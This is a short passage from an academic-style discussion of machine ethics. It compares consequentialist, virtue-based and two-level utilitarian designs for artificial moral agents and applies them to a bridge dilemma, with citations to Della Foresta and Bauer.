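Designers who go ahead must also choose a moral theory. Della Foresta (2020) considers consequentialism the most plausible basis for machine ethics. Bauer (2020), in *Virtuous vs. utilitarian artificial moral agents*, compares a proposed design based on virtue theory with a two-level utilitarian design, which combines established moral rules with a utility calculator. Bauer prefers the utilitarian design because it can capture the most important features of the virtue-based one and has further benefits. In Dargasz's bridge scenario, a two-level utilitarian agent could follow a rule against pushing people unless it calculated that waiting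 would lead to too many deaths. This would give it the sensitivity to risk that the reason-based agent lacks, but someone would still have to set the threshold.
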